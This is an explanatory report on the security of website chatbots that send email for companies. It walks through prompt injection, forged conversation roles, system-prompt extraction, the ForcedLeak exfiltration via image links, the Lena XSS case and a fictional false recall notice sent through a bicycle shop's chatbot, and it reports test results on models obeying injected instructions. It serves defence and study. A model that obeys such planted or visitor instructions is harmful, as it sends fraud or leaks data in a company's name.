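# Website chatbots that send email in a company's name: prompt injection, impersonation and human approval

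## How a website chatbot comes to send email for a company

A website chatbot answers visitors' questions in a small window on a company's pages. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many companies have connected their chatbots to a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Small firms often do this with a plugin, a ready-made add-on for the website. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) found the code of 17 such plugins on more than 17,000 websites in April 2025.

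Some of these chatbots can also look up orders, book appointments, search the web or send messages. A natural sender address for a chatbot's email is one such as support@, which customers already know and which names no individual. But anyone who opens the website can type to the chatbot, so strangers have some influence over what is sent from that address. How much influence they have depends on the send path, which is the series of steps from a visitor's message to an email leaving the company's mail server.

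### A bicycle shop with one tool

Larkfield Cycles, a fictional bicycle shop, has a website chatbot with a single tool, send_email(to, subject, body), which sends email from support@larkfield.example. The owner wrote the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model before any visitor writes. The prompt contains the shop's prices and opening hours and tells the model to answer questions about bicycles and repairs and to email information to customers who ask for it.

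One afternoon a visitor named Ines asks what a basic service costs and how long it takes. The chatbot replies that it costs 65 euros and takes two working days. Ines asks for that in an email and types her address. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out:

```
send_email(
  to      = "ines@mailbox.example",
  subject = "Basic service at Larkfield Cycles",
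  body    = "Hello Ines, a basic service costs 65 euros and takes
             two working days. Kind regards, Larkfield Cycles"
)
```

A few seconds later the email is in Ines's inbox. She supplied the address, the owner supplied the price, and the model wrote the text, which nobody at the shop has read.

### From the chat window to the inbox

The chat window is code that runs in Ines's browser and sends her messages to a server. So far all the text is hers, and she hasn't logged in, because the shop doesn't require it for chat. The server needs the earlier messages in the conversation as well as her latest one. Some plugins store the earlier messages on a server. Eight of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined left them in the visitor's browser, which sent them back with each new message, so a visitor could alter them.

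With the WordPress plugins in the same study, the visitor's message goes to the website's own server, which contacts the model provider using an access key that the website's owner pays for. With the commercial plugins that work on any site, the message goes through the server of the plugin company, which handles the access keys and charges a subscription. Either server combines the system prompt, the conversation, a description of the available tools and often some passages from the website into one long input for the model. The website's owner and the visitor have each written part of that input, and so have other people if the passages include customer reviews.

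To keep these contributions apart, the server labels each with a message role that identifies its source. The system role is for the company's instructions, the user role for the visitor's messages, the assistant role for the model's own earlier replies and the tool role for the results of tool calls. Providers train their models to give system messages the most authority and user and tool messages less, which researchers call the instruction hierarchy. This arrangement relies on visitors being able to write only in the user role, which depends on how carefully the company's software was written, because that software attaches the labels. Even when every label is correct, the model can still depart from the hierarchy, because training gives it only a tendency to prioritize system messages.

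The model can answer with text for the chat window or with a tool call. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, sets out the procedure in five steps:

1. The company's application sends the model a request that includes a list of tools.
2. The model returns the name of a tool and its arguments.
3. The application runs its own code with those arguments.
4. The application reports the result to the model.
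5. The model writes its final reply or makes further calls.

The shop's code, not the model, therefore sends the email, and that code could reject the model's request. A "strict" setting makes the model's arguments fit the format that the developer declared, but if the format only requires "to" to be a string, it allows any email address.

Developers also choose which arguments the model fills in. OpenAI advises them not to make the model supply a value that the application already knows, such as the number of an order the customer has picked from a menu. According to Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents*, however, chatbots and other agents built with Copilot Studio fill in each input of a workflow tool themselves by default, for example from the user's message. The builder can enter a fixed value or a formula instead.

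The shop's code now passes the three pieces of text to a mail service. It logs in with a credential that the owner stored when setting up the chatbot, and does not use Ines's identity. In Copilot Studio, users can sign in with their own accounts, which limits the agent to what those accounts allow, or the agent can use the stored credentials of whoever built it. Microsoft warns that stored credentials may let users perform actions that only the builder's account permits, yet both options are on by default. A public chatbot will usually need the stored credentials, because its visitors have no accounts in the shop's mail system.

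The last item is the shared mailbox, a company address that several people or programs use. Microsoft's *About shared mailboxes* explains that administrators block direct sign-in to the mailbox and give individual accounts permission to send as the shared address. Software can use the same permission. WPO365's *Send from a Shared Mailbox*, the manual for a WordPress mail plugin, describes a setting that lets a website submit its mail through one employee's mailbox while the recipient sees only the shared address. A human reply from the shared mailbox also appears to come from the shared address and not from the person who wrote it, so Ines cannot tell from the sender line whether a mechanic or the chatbot wrote to her.

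### Four kinds of sending function

The shop gave its chatbot the widest kind of sending function. Narrower kinds leave less of the message open to the visitor.

| Function | Recipient | Subject | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to staff | An internal address that the company sets | Fixed | Fixed wording, perhaps with a topic filled in |
| Transcript of the chat | Staff, or an address that the visitor types | Fixed | The conversation, copied by software |
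| Reply to the visitor | The address in the customer's account, or one that the visitor types | Fixed, or written by the model | Written by the model in response to the visitor |
| Free-form mail | Any address | Written by the model | Written by the model |

A visitor controls little beyond whether and when a notice to staff goes out, but only if code fixes everything else about it. Kaya and colleagues describe a notification tool for Slack, a workplace messaging service, that reports when a visitor has mentioned a certain topic. The model supplied both the topic and the channel that received the notice, and only the wording of its instructions limited it to the intended values.

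A transcript reproduces the visitor's lines word for word, but its labels show who wrote what, so a reader is less likely to take a visitor's sentence for a statement by the shop. A reply has no such labels, and all of it is in the company's voice, however much the visitor shaped it.

Replies and transcripts can also go to the wrong person. If the customer has logged in, code can take the address from the account. Without a login, the chatbot has only the address the visitor typed, and Ines could as easily have typed her neighbour's. The contents can be unsafe even when the address is correct. Microsoft's security researchers describe an agent that processes mail to an invoice@ address and sends each sender a confirmation. In their scenario, an outsider sends it an email with hidden instructions to search the company's files and mail back what it finds.

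With free-form mail, the model fills in all three fields. This kind of tool is also easy to build. The sample code in OpenAI's guide includes a send_email function that takes "to" and "body" as arguments, which is nearly the same as the bicycle shop's tool.

### Sender authentication

The server that receives the email has no access to this history. It gets a message with support@larkfield.example in the From line and must determine whether that domain authorized it. Three checks, together called sender authentication, help it do this.

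With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the machine delivering the message is on that list. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending side adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver verifies with a public key from the signing domain. The domain's owner thereby claims "some responsibility" for the message, according to the IETF standard, *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*.

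Neither SPF nor DKIM requires the domain it verifies to match the one in the From line that the recipient reads, so a fraudster could pass both checks with his own domain and still put the shop's address there. DMARC adds that requirement. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current version, in which a message passes if it passes SPF or DKIM with a domain that matches the one in the From line. "Strict" alignment requires the two domains to be identical, while "relaxed" alignment requires only that they belong to the same organisation, so mail.larkfield.example would match larkfield.example. The domain's owner can ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail, but receivers don't have to comply.

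The email to Ines passes authentication because the shop has put its mail service on the SPF list, the service signs with the shop's domain, and the domains used in both checks match the From line. If another visitor talks the chatbot into emailing a stranger about a made-up unpaid bill, that email also passes, because the shop's code submitted it through the shop's mail service with the shop's credentials.

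DMARC is working as designed here. It is meant to stop spoofing, the use of a domain without its owner's permission, and the shop gave permission when it connected the chatbot to the mail service. Herr and Levine write that a pass shows only that the owner authorised the use of the domain, and that it carries no "explicit or implicit value assertion" about the message. They say the standard does not cover content analysis or the authentication of anything other than domains. A pass does not show that the support desk sent the message, let alone that anyone at the company meant to say what is in it.

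A pass also lets receiving servers link a message to the domain's reputation. A fraudulent email from the chatbot would benefit from the shop's good reputation, and enough of them could damage the reputation that the shop's ordinary invoices and order confirmations rely on.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the chat. In indirect injection, the text is in material the model reads, such as a review, a form or an email, and the person chatting may not know it is there. Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which a user tries to get past the safeguards of the model's provider. Prompt injection also involves the company that built the application, whose instructions the attacker wants to override. The text can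 look like an ordinary request. Ines was entitled to ask for prices by email, but an equally polite request to send a stranger a false bill is prompt injection, because the shop never gave its visitors the right to write to strangers in its name.

Prompt injection resembles an older problem, SQL injection, in which text from a web form reaches a database and runs as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models offer no such separation. A model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text before it, whoever wrote it. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix, and the post recommends thinking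 of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority induces it to use that authority for them. The name comes from a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* about a computer company whose customers shared a machine. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a certain directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to overwrite that file, though the customer did not, and the billing records were lost. The compiler, as Hardy put it, "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate. His remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it.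 A customer without a token for the billing file could then not direct the compiler to it.

The bicycle shop's chatbot is in the same position as the compiler, because its authority to send from support@ comes from the shop but the address to send to comes from the visitor. An important difference, according to David C, is that developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but a language model will stay confusable, so the sensible course is to limit what it can do. The post cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. An anonymous visitor has no right to send mail as Larkfield Cycles, and the chatbot is always reading a visitor's words, so the rule, taken literally, would never allow it to use its free-form tool.

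### Personal assistants and public chatbots

Earlier research on prompt injection concentrated on more advanced products such as personal assistants. A personal assistant acts on behalf of the person who types to it, who is called its principal. A user who tells her assistant to send a foolish email from her own account could have sent it herself, so the main danger is text written by other people. In another scenario from Microsoft's researchers, an insider plants instructions in a shared document. An agent that opens files under the signed-in user's identity reads the instructions and tries to email a confidential file to an outsider.

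A public chatbot acts for a company that is not in the conversation. The person typing may be a customer or an attacker, and both have the same access. Kaya and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker can do only what any visitor can, which is to chat, browse and perhaps post a review.

Some safeguards that work for a personal assistant don't work for a chatbot on a public website. Copilot Studio can ask the user for confirmation before a tool runs, an option that Microsoft recommends for sensitive uses but leaves off by default. A personal assistant would be asking the person whose name will be on the email, whereas the bicycle shop's chatbot would be asking the visitor, and an attacker will agree. The shop's other defences may not detect the attack either, because the chatbot has permission to send email and the mail service records an ordinary message from an authorised account.

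## How a visitor's words end up in a company email

Larkfield Cycles could add a rule to the system prompt that the chatbot may email only the person it is talking to. The model would probably follow this rule in most conversations. But the rule would be text in the same input as the visitor's messages, which may contain conflicting instructions.

### Instructions and data in one stream

In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) groups prompt injection and SQL injection with the buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends a string of data so long that it turns into computer commands. In all three attacks, a computer treats data as instructions.

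Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by fixing the command in advance and treating whatever the user enters only as data. The message roles in a chatbot's input give no comparable protection, although they also appear to separate instructions from data. Software joins the system prompt, the conversation and any passages from the website into one sequence of tokens, and the role labels are also tokens in that sequence. No component prevents a visitor's words from working as an instruction. Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive acknowledge in a Google paper on agent security that current models "do not provide rigorous separation" between the parts of a prompt (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*).

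A public chatbot has a further difficulty, because the shop wants it to act on what visitors write. When Ines asked the chatbot to email her the price, she was giving an instruction, and a chatbot that treated her words only as data could not have done what she asked. Even if a model could perfectly tell instructions from data, it would still have to determine which instructions a visitor is entitled to give. The answer depends on the shop's policy and often on facts outside the conversation.

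David C lists three ways researchers are trying to make injection harder: detecting attempts, training models to prefer the developer's instructions, and marking which parts of the input are data. He considers these techniques worth using but warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Willison objects to warnings in the system prompt for the same reason. He adds that a model's responses vary, so a warning that works in testing may still fail later. He is also suspicious of commercial filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. The objection is especially strong for a public website, because an attacker can open a new chat after every failure.

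### A rule in the system prompt is a request

An access control is a check that software makes on every request. If the shop's code compares the "to" address with a permitted one and rejects everything else, the check works the same way whatever the visitor wrote and however the model understood it. A system prompt rule leaves the decision to the model, which the visitor's words also influence. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of a widely used security guide, therefore advises developers to put authorisation in the systems that carry out an action and check every request there.

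Keeping the rule secret does not help much either. Malte Heinzelmann and Florian Port tested an AI email program called Shortwave and report in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that they obtained its system prompt and the names and parameters of all its functions through the chat feature. A visitor who learns a rule's exact wording can look for a request it does not cover.

System prompt rules give the model the company's instructions, which prevents many mistakes with honest visitors and makes some attacks harder. But they are a poor basis for estimating how much damage an attack could do. For that, David C recommends assuming the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the model's tools. For Larkfield Cycles, the worst case would be a public web form with To, Subject and Body fields and a button that sends the result from support@larkfield.example. No shop owner would knowingly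 publish such a form, and a chatbot with a free-form mail tool differs from it only in that the model sometimes refuses.

### The OWASP categories

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP, is a nonprofit foundation whose lists of common risks many developers use as checklists. OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its Top 10 for applications that use large language models in August 2026. Three of its entries apply directly to a chatbot that sends email: prompt injection (first), excessive agency (third) and improper output handling (tenth).

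OWASP defines prompt injection broadly, as input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Even an ordinary customer who means no harm could send such input. The bicycle shop's chatbot is clearly vulnerable to prompt injection, but so is every model that reads untrusted text, so the category does not help the owner much. It describes how an attacker gains influence over the chatbot, but not what he can do with that influence.

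Excessive agency describes what he can do, and it fits the shop best. It means that an application can take damaging actions when the model's output is wrong, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the reason. OWASP traces it to three causes, and the shop's chatbot has all of them:

- **Excessive functionality.** The shop needs to send information to people who ask for it, but the tool writes to anyone about anything.
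- **Excessive permissions.** The stored credential lets the chatbot send any message as support@.
- **Excessive autonomy.** Nobody at the shop sees a message before it goes out.

OWASP illustrates the problem with a personal assistant that needs to read its user's email but has a plugin that can also send it. An attacker's email could make the assistant search the mailbox and forward what it finds. OWASP suggests using a plugin that can only read email, using a login that permits only reading, or having the user check each draft and press "send". The first two remedies do not suit a shop whose chatbot is supposed to send email. For the third, an employee would have to check and send the drafts, because the user of a public website's chatbot is the visitor.

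Excessive agency applies whatever caused the faulty output, so it also covers ordinary mistakes by the model. If the model invents a discount and puts it in an email, the customer has a written offer from the shop even though nobody attacked the chatbot.

Improper output handling concerns what software does with the model's text. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends treating the model like any other user and checking its output before using it. In one of its examples, a program inserts model-written text into an email template without escaping it, that is, without converting characters that have a special meaning in HTML. The category covers technical faults in a message but not false statements in technically correct plain text.

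OWASP has a separate list for agentic applications, in which the model chooses actions and may carry memory from one session to the next. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes the first entry, agent goal hijack, as redirecting an agent's goals or plans through injected instructions or poisoned content. A planted review that made the shop's chatbot start writing to strangers would be an example. The category fits less well when a visitor politely asks the chatbot to email someone else, because the chatbot would still be pursuing its goal of sending information on request while doing harm. The second entry, tool misuse, fits better because it includes the misuse of legitimate tools through ambiguous instructions.

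The rankings are weaker evidence than the definitions. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a security vendor, explains that three quarters of the 2026 ranking came from a vote among practitioners and one quarter from incident data. The data covered 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP's explanation is that companies defend against it so heavily that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count could equally be low because attackers rarely try it, and the figures aren't enough to tell which. A small shop's badly configured chatbot is also unlikely to appear in a vulnerability database. The vote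 and the incident data agreed on excessive agency, which makes its rise from sixth place to third more convincing.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison argues that an AI agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can use text to instruct such an agent to fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

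The trifecta is a test for data theft, so an owner who relied on it alone would overlook the main danger of a simple mail chatbot. The bicycle shop's chatbot reads untrusted content whenever anyone uses it, and it can send email to any address. It seems to pass the test because it has no access to customer accounts or internal files, but a fraudster doesn't need any data to make it send a stranger a false message from the shop.

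Such a chatbot can also read private data, because the conversation itself can be private. Suppose that the server adds customer reviews to the model's input and one of them contains planted instructions. Ines has typed her email address and perhaps mentioned when she will be away from home. The instructions could make the model send a second email, with a copy of her conversation, to whoever wrote the review. All three parts of the trifecta are then present, even though the owner never connected a customer database. If the owner later adds a tool for looking up orders, an attacker could steal much more.

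Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues proposed a broader principle in a 2025 paper on design patterns for agents, which Willison discusses. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, they argue, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The principle covers both the false message and the stolen conversation. It is much more demanding, because every conversation with a public chatbot begins with untrusted input. A shop that followed it strictly could let the chatbot send a price list to a confirmed address, but not write freely to any address a visitor supplies.

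### The parts of an email

The harm a message can do depends on which parts of it a visitor can influence. The bicycle shop's tool exposes three fields to the model. Other tools expose more, and carelessly written code can expose fields the developer did not intend to.

| Part | Who can influence it | Possible harm | Check that would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To | The visitor, through the model | Unwanted or fraudulent mail to strangers or to the company's own staff | Code takes the address from the customer's account or accepts only one that the customer has confirmed |
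| Cc and Bcc | The visitor, if the tool has these fields or a line break can add them | One request reaches many people, and Bcc hides them from each other | Leave both fields out of the tool and reject line breaks |
| Reply-To | The visitor, in the same two ways | Replies to a genuine company address go to a fraudster | Code always sets the company's own address |
| Subject | The visitor, through the model | A false alarm that people see before they open the message | Fixed wording |
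| Body | The visitor and anyone whose text the model reads | False bills, offers or warnings in the company's voice | Fixed wording with values from company records, or staff approval |
| Links | The same people as for the body | A fake login page, or private data hidden in a web address | Allow only listed pages and show the full address |
| Attachments | The visitor, if the tool accepts uploads or file names | Malware, or an internal file sent outside | Code attaches only files from a fixed list |

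The table omits the From line because the shop's code sets it. The visitor has no need to change it, since sending from the shop's support@ address is what makes the attack worthwhile.

Staff may be easier to deceive than strangers, because an email from support@ looks to them like a note from a colleague. A visitor could give the chatbot the bookkeeper's address, for example, so the tool needs a check on addresses inside the company too.

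The Reply-To field sets the address that the recipient's mail program uses for replies. DMARC checks the domain in the From line and ignores Reply-To, so a message can pass authentication even though replies go to another domain. The recipient might notice the different address when replying, but the original message would look normal.

An attacker may be able to corrupt the body of an email even when the software controls who receives it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. If the software fixes the plan before the model reads the calendar, a malicious calendar entry cannot change the recipient, but it can still corrupt the text the boss receives. The body is also the hardest part to check automatically. Code can test whether an address is on a list, but it generally cannot verify a sentence about a refund unless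 the refund appears in the shop's records.

Links are easier to check, though a link's visible text may not match its destination. Heinzelmann and Port hid instructions in an email to a Shortwave user. Shortwave's assistant then defended the phishing message as legitimate and displayed links that appeared to lead to Shortwave's domain but led elsewhere. Shortwave responded by adding a warning box that shows the full address before a link opens. People who receive the bicycle shop's emails may not see such a warning, so the shop has to check the links before sending.

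### Output handling in email

Some of these harms come from the email format and are possible with any software that copies strangers' text into an email. An email begins with header lines such as To, Subject and Reply-To, followed by an empty line and then the body. If a program pastes text into a header, a line break in that text ends the header, and the text after it can become a new header.

Spammers used this flaw, called email header injection, against web contact forms long before language models existed. A typical form sent email only to the website's owner, but it copied the visitor's address or subject into a header. A spammer could add a line break and a Bcc line to either field, and the form would send his advertisement to a list of strangers. He could also add an empty line to end the headers early and start the body with his own text.

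A chatbot can bring the flaw back if its developer trusts the values a model puts in a tool call more than text from a form. The subject in a tool call is a string, which may contain a line break. Tool calls usually arrive as JSON, a data format that represents a line break as a short code. The code becomes an actual line break only when the program decodes it, so a check on the undecoded text could miss it. The reliable remedy is to decode first, reject line breaks in every value meant for a header, and let a well-tested mail library build the message. Unlike prompt injection, this flaw can be fixed completely, because the check looks for a few characters and doesn't depend on what the text means.

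HTML causes a similar problem in the body. If the shop's template inserts the model's text without escaping it, a visitor who influences that text may be able to add a button, an image or a misleading link. OWASP describes an attacker getting a model to write JavaScript into a marketing email, where it runs in vulnerable mail programs. Most mail programs block scripts, so a convincing fake button is the more realistic danger. Escaping the text makes any HTML in it appear as ordinary characters. Sending the email as plain text offers more protection because the reader sees the actual web address, although many mail programs still make it clickable.

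Different programs can also parse the same address field differently. The "to" field of an email may hold a display name, quotation marks, angle brackets and several addresses separated by commas. Suppose the shop allows mail only to its own staff, and its code tests whether the string ends in @larkfield.example. The mail library might parse the same string as two addresses and send the message to both, including the first, which the code did not check. The code can avoid this by accepting only a single plain address, parsing it once, and passing the result to both the check and the mail library.

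### Lena and ForcedLeak

Two cases from 2025 show what can happen when software displays a model's output without checking it. Both started with text that an outsider could submit through a company's public website, though neither involved a chatbot sending email.

In August 2025 researchers reported a flaw in Lena, the customer service chatbot on the website of the computer maker Lenovo. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how a 400-character message asked a product question and requested the answer in HTML that contained active code. Lena, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, answered with the code included. Lenovo's server saved the answer in the conversation history, and a browser that opened the history ran the code. This type of flaw is called cross-site scripting.

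The visitor could then ask for a human. When the support agent opened the chat, the code ran in the agent's browser and sent the agent's session cookie, a piece of data that keeps someone logged in, to the researchers' server. With that cookie, an attacker could enter the support system as the agent without a password. Cybernews also suggested attackers might run commands on Lenovo's systems or install backdoors, but its researchers did not attempt this. Lenovo confirmed the cross-site scripting flaw and said it had fixed it.

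In this case, the employee who read the conversation was at risk. Employees who review a chatbot's emails in a draft queue face a similar risk. If the review page displays a draft as unescaped HTML, malicious code in the draft can run in the reviewer's browser before anyone decides whether to send the email.

ForcedLeak, the second case, affected Agentforce, a Salesforce product that companies use to run AI agents on their customer data. The security firm Noma entered instructions in a web form that potential customers use to contact a company. Salesforce stored the text as an ordinary record. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, the instructions took effect only when an employee later asked Agentforce about that record, so the attacker did not have to be present. The flaw received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

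The agent could send the data out without an email tool. According to Willison's *ForcedLeak*, the instructions made it end its answer with an image whose web address contained the email addresses of other potential customers. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent those email addresses to the server in the link. Salesforce had a list of domains that images could load from, but one had expired. Noma's researchers registered it and received the data there.

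Salesforce secured the domain again and stopped its agents from sending output to web addresses outside a trusted list. It had these fixes in place by 8 September 2025, before the flaw became public on 25 September, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* (2025). The fixes closed the route by which the data left but did not make the model better at recognising planted instructions. This was a sensible choice because instructions are hard to separate from data. But Salesforce already had a list before the attack, so a company that relies on one has to keep it up to date. A chatbot that sends email needs such a list too, since an image in an email can carry data to an outside server when the recipient's mail program loads it.

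### A false recall notice from the bicycle shop

Careful output handling would not have stopped the following attack. A visitor named Viktor tells the Larkfield chatbot that his aunt bought a bicycle from the shop and does not like using chat. He asks the chatbot to email her that the manufacturer has recalled her brakes and that she can arrange a refund by phone. He supplies her address and gives his own number as the one to call. The woman is not his aunt, and there is no recall.

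Viktor's message reaches the server correctly labeled with the user role. It contains no code and no request to ignore instructions, so a filter that looks for typical attack phrases finds nothing. The system prompt instructs the model to email information to customers who ask for it, and does not mention recalls. A cautious model might answer that it cannot confirm the recall, but one more inclined to comply writes a friendly, well-worded safety notice and requests the send_email tool.

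From then on, every check concerns format or permission. The tool call fits the declared format because it has three strings in the right places. The shop's code finds one valid address and no line breaks, HTML or links. The mail service accepts the shop's credential, and the message passes the receiving server's SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks. Every component works correctly, yet the woman receives a false recall notice from a shop she may know. If she phones, she reaches Viktor, but an email reply goes to the real shared mailbox, where an employee may learn of the fraud.

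Suppose the owner has added the rule allowing email only to the person in the chat. Viktor leaves out the aunt, says the address is his own, and asks for a written reminder of the recall. The model can follow the rule as well as its information allows and still email the wrong person, because nothing in the conversation shows who owns the address. Better training would not fix this, but code could require the owner of the address to confirm it first. Code could also refuse to send a recall notice that has no matching entry in the shop's records.

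### Transcripts that carry a visitor's text

A chatbot can also send a stranger's words in the company's name even when the model makes no mistake. Suppose the shop replaces the free-form mail tool with a button that emails the visitor a copy of the chat. Ordinary software, rather than the model, copies the conversation, adds the subject "Your chat with Larkfield Cycles" and sends it to whatever address the visitor types.

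Viktor types his false recall notice into the chat as his own message. The model correctly replies that it knows of no recall and that he should contact the shop. He then presses the button and enters the woman's address. She receives an authenticated email from support@larkfield.example that begins with Viktor's text, followed by the model's correction. The model followed the shop's instructions throughout, so this is not prompt injection. A better model or a stricter system prompt would change only the model's reply.

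The labels in the transcript protect the recipient less than they seem to. Many inboxes display the first words of a message next to the subject, and here those words would be Viktor's. Some chat windows also ask visitors for a name and use it as the label, so if Viktor enters the shop's name, his text appears under that name. If the software does not escape his message, he can also add a link or a button.

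This function accepts a recipient and a message from an anonymous visitor and sends the message with the shop's credentials, as the free-form tool did. The developer may not see the risk, since the function only copies text and the model cannot call it. Security testers have found the same weakness in commercial chat products. The shop could remove most of the risk by sending transcripts only to confirmed addresses, or by letting visitors download the conversation instead.

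## Surveys and laboratory experiments

Viktor's false recall notice is an invented case. The risk to real companies depends on how many public chatbots can send messages and how often their models comply with requests like his. Researchers have surveyed public chatbots and tested language models in simulated shops and mailboxes, but have rarely studied chatbots that send email.

### Chatbots on public websites

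Kaya and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the code of their 17 plugins, seven of which work only with WordPress. The August 2024 archive covers 38.3 million registered domains. One of the plugins appeared on 10,417 of them, or about one in 3,700. By April 2025 the number had grown to 17,474. The sites included those of local governments, universities, charities and international airports.

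In September 2024, the researchers visited 200 randomly chosen sites with a chatbot plugin's code on the page and found working chatbots on 125. A common fault was that the owner had used up the site's OpenAI quota. An owner who hasn't noticed that the chatbot has stopped working may also miss a strange message from it. The count leaves out larger customer service products such as Zendesk and Intercom, so the true number of public chatbots is higher.

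The eight plugins that kept the conversation in the visitor's browser did not check it when the browser sent it back. All eight accepted forged assistant messages, and seven also accepted forged system messages. None showed the forgery to the website's owner. The researchers asked 300 live chatbots for their system prompts to measure how much this helps an attacker. A plain request worked on 1% of them, and adding a forged system message raised the rate to 56%.

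The researchers reported the flaw to the plugins' developers in October 2024. By December, the developers of the most widely used plugin had fixed it by keeping the conversation on a server. The developers of the second most popular plugin left it unfixed because some of the plugin's functions depend on editing earlier messages, though the plugin now logs a warning. The seven plugins without a fix were on about 5,700 sites in April 2025.

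Chatbots can also pick up text planted on a website. Fifteen of the plugins could copy text from the site's pages for the chatbot to use, and in the researchers' tests they copied customer reviews along with the shop's own descriptions. Seven plugins then passed this text to the model in the system role.

Kaya and colleagues looked for chatbots that already used customers' text, to avoid planting anything on real websites. They chose 100 online shops with the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments and 36 showed them on product pages. They asked each of the 36 chatbots about a particular customer's complaint, and 13 answered with details from the reviews. The true share may be higher, because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers.

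### Chatbots with tools

A forged conversation or a planted review can do much more damage if the chatbot has tools. The most popular plugin introduced tools in February 2025. In April, Kaya and colleagues found 144 of its chatbots with at least one active tool, about 2% of the sites that used the plugin. Web search was active on 43, appointment booking through Calendly on 40 and Slack notifications on 10. Another 42 had tools that the website's own developers had written.

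The researchers could not examine the code of these custom tools without interfering with the websites. Descriptions that the plugin leaked suggested some of the tools looked up orders, recovered passwords or generated email. Any chatbot in the group that sent email was probably one of the 42, but the paper does not count how many did. The scan came only two months after the plugin introduced tools, so many more sites may use them now.

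Companies also build public chatbots with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Researchers at the security company Zenity searched the internet for such agents and found more than 3,500, according to *Pwn the Enterprise*, a post about their talk at the Black Hat security conference. The count includes every agent they could find from outside, whatever its tools. They later took control of a customer service agent built with the same product.

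In February 2026 Microsoft published a list of ten mistakes that its security staff often see in companies' agents. The bicycle shop has made three of them. It let people use its agent without logging in, gave the agent a free-form email tool in which the model chooses the recipient and the content while it runs, and had the agent act with the credentials of the employee who built it.

Microsoft thinks people usually make such mistakes for convenience. For example, an employee adds an email action for a test and never restricts the recipient, or turns off the login because only colleagues are supposed to have the link. The list comes with search queries that companies can run to find and count their own risky agents, including those that send email with fields the model fills in. Microsoft does not say how many risky agents it has found among its customers.

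None of these sources counts public chatbots that send email. Kaya and colleagues counted websites with certain plugins and one plugin's tools, Zenity counted agents that outsiders could reach, and Microsoft gave no numbers. Open access and free-form email both occur in practice, but nobody has measured how many chatbots have both.

### Misusing a notification tool

Kaya and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to the bicycle shop's situation. They built a simulated shop from 35 product pages of a water bottle manufacturer. Its chatbot had the Slack notification tool, with nearly the same instructions that the most popular plugin supplies. The instructions were to post a notice in the #notifications channel whenever a visitor mentioned the brand or a purchase. The model supplied only the channel and the topic, and the rest of the notice was fixed.

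The simulated attacker wanted the notice to appear in #general, which the whole company reads, with a link to a malicious website in place of the topic. Employees might trust the link because it came from their own company's tool. A run counted as a success only if the model called the tool with both the attacker's channel and link.

The researchers tested 11 models from three providers with three system prompts, two of them based on prompts from real websites. The loosest prompt told the model to act as a sales agent but set no firm limits on other tasks. A stricter one told it not to perform tasks unrelated to its role, and the strictest also banned programming. The researchers sent the attack either as an ordinary user message or as a forged message in a more trusted role, and ran each combination ten times.

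Attacks sent as ordinary user messages succeeded in 124 of 330 runs, or 38%. The choice of model affected the success rate far more than the system prompt, which made almost no difference. Of the 110 runs with each prompt, the attacks succeeded in 41 with the loosest, 42 with the stricter one and 41 with the strictest.

| Provider | Models | Successes with an ordinary user message | Successes with a forged assistant message |
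|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1, o4-mini | 2 of 150 | 37 of 150 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 | 32 of 90 | 79 of 90 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90 of 90 | 89 of 90 |

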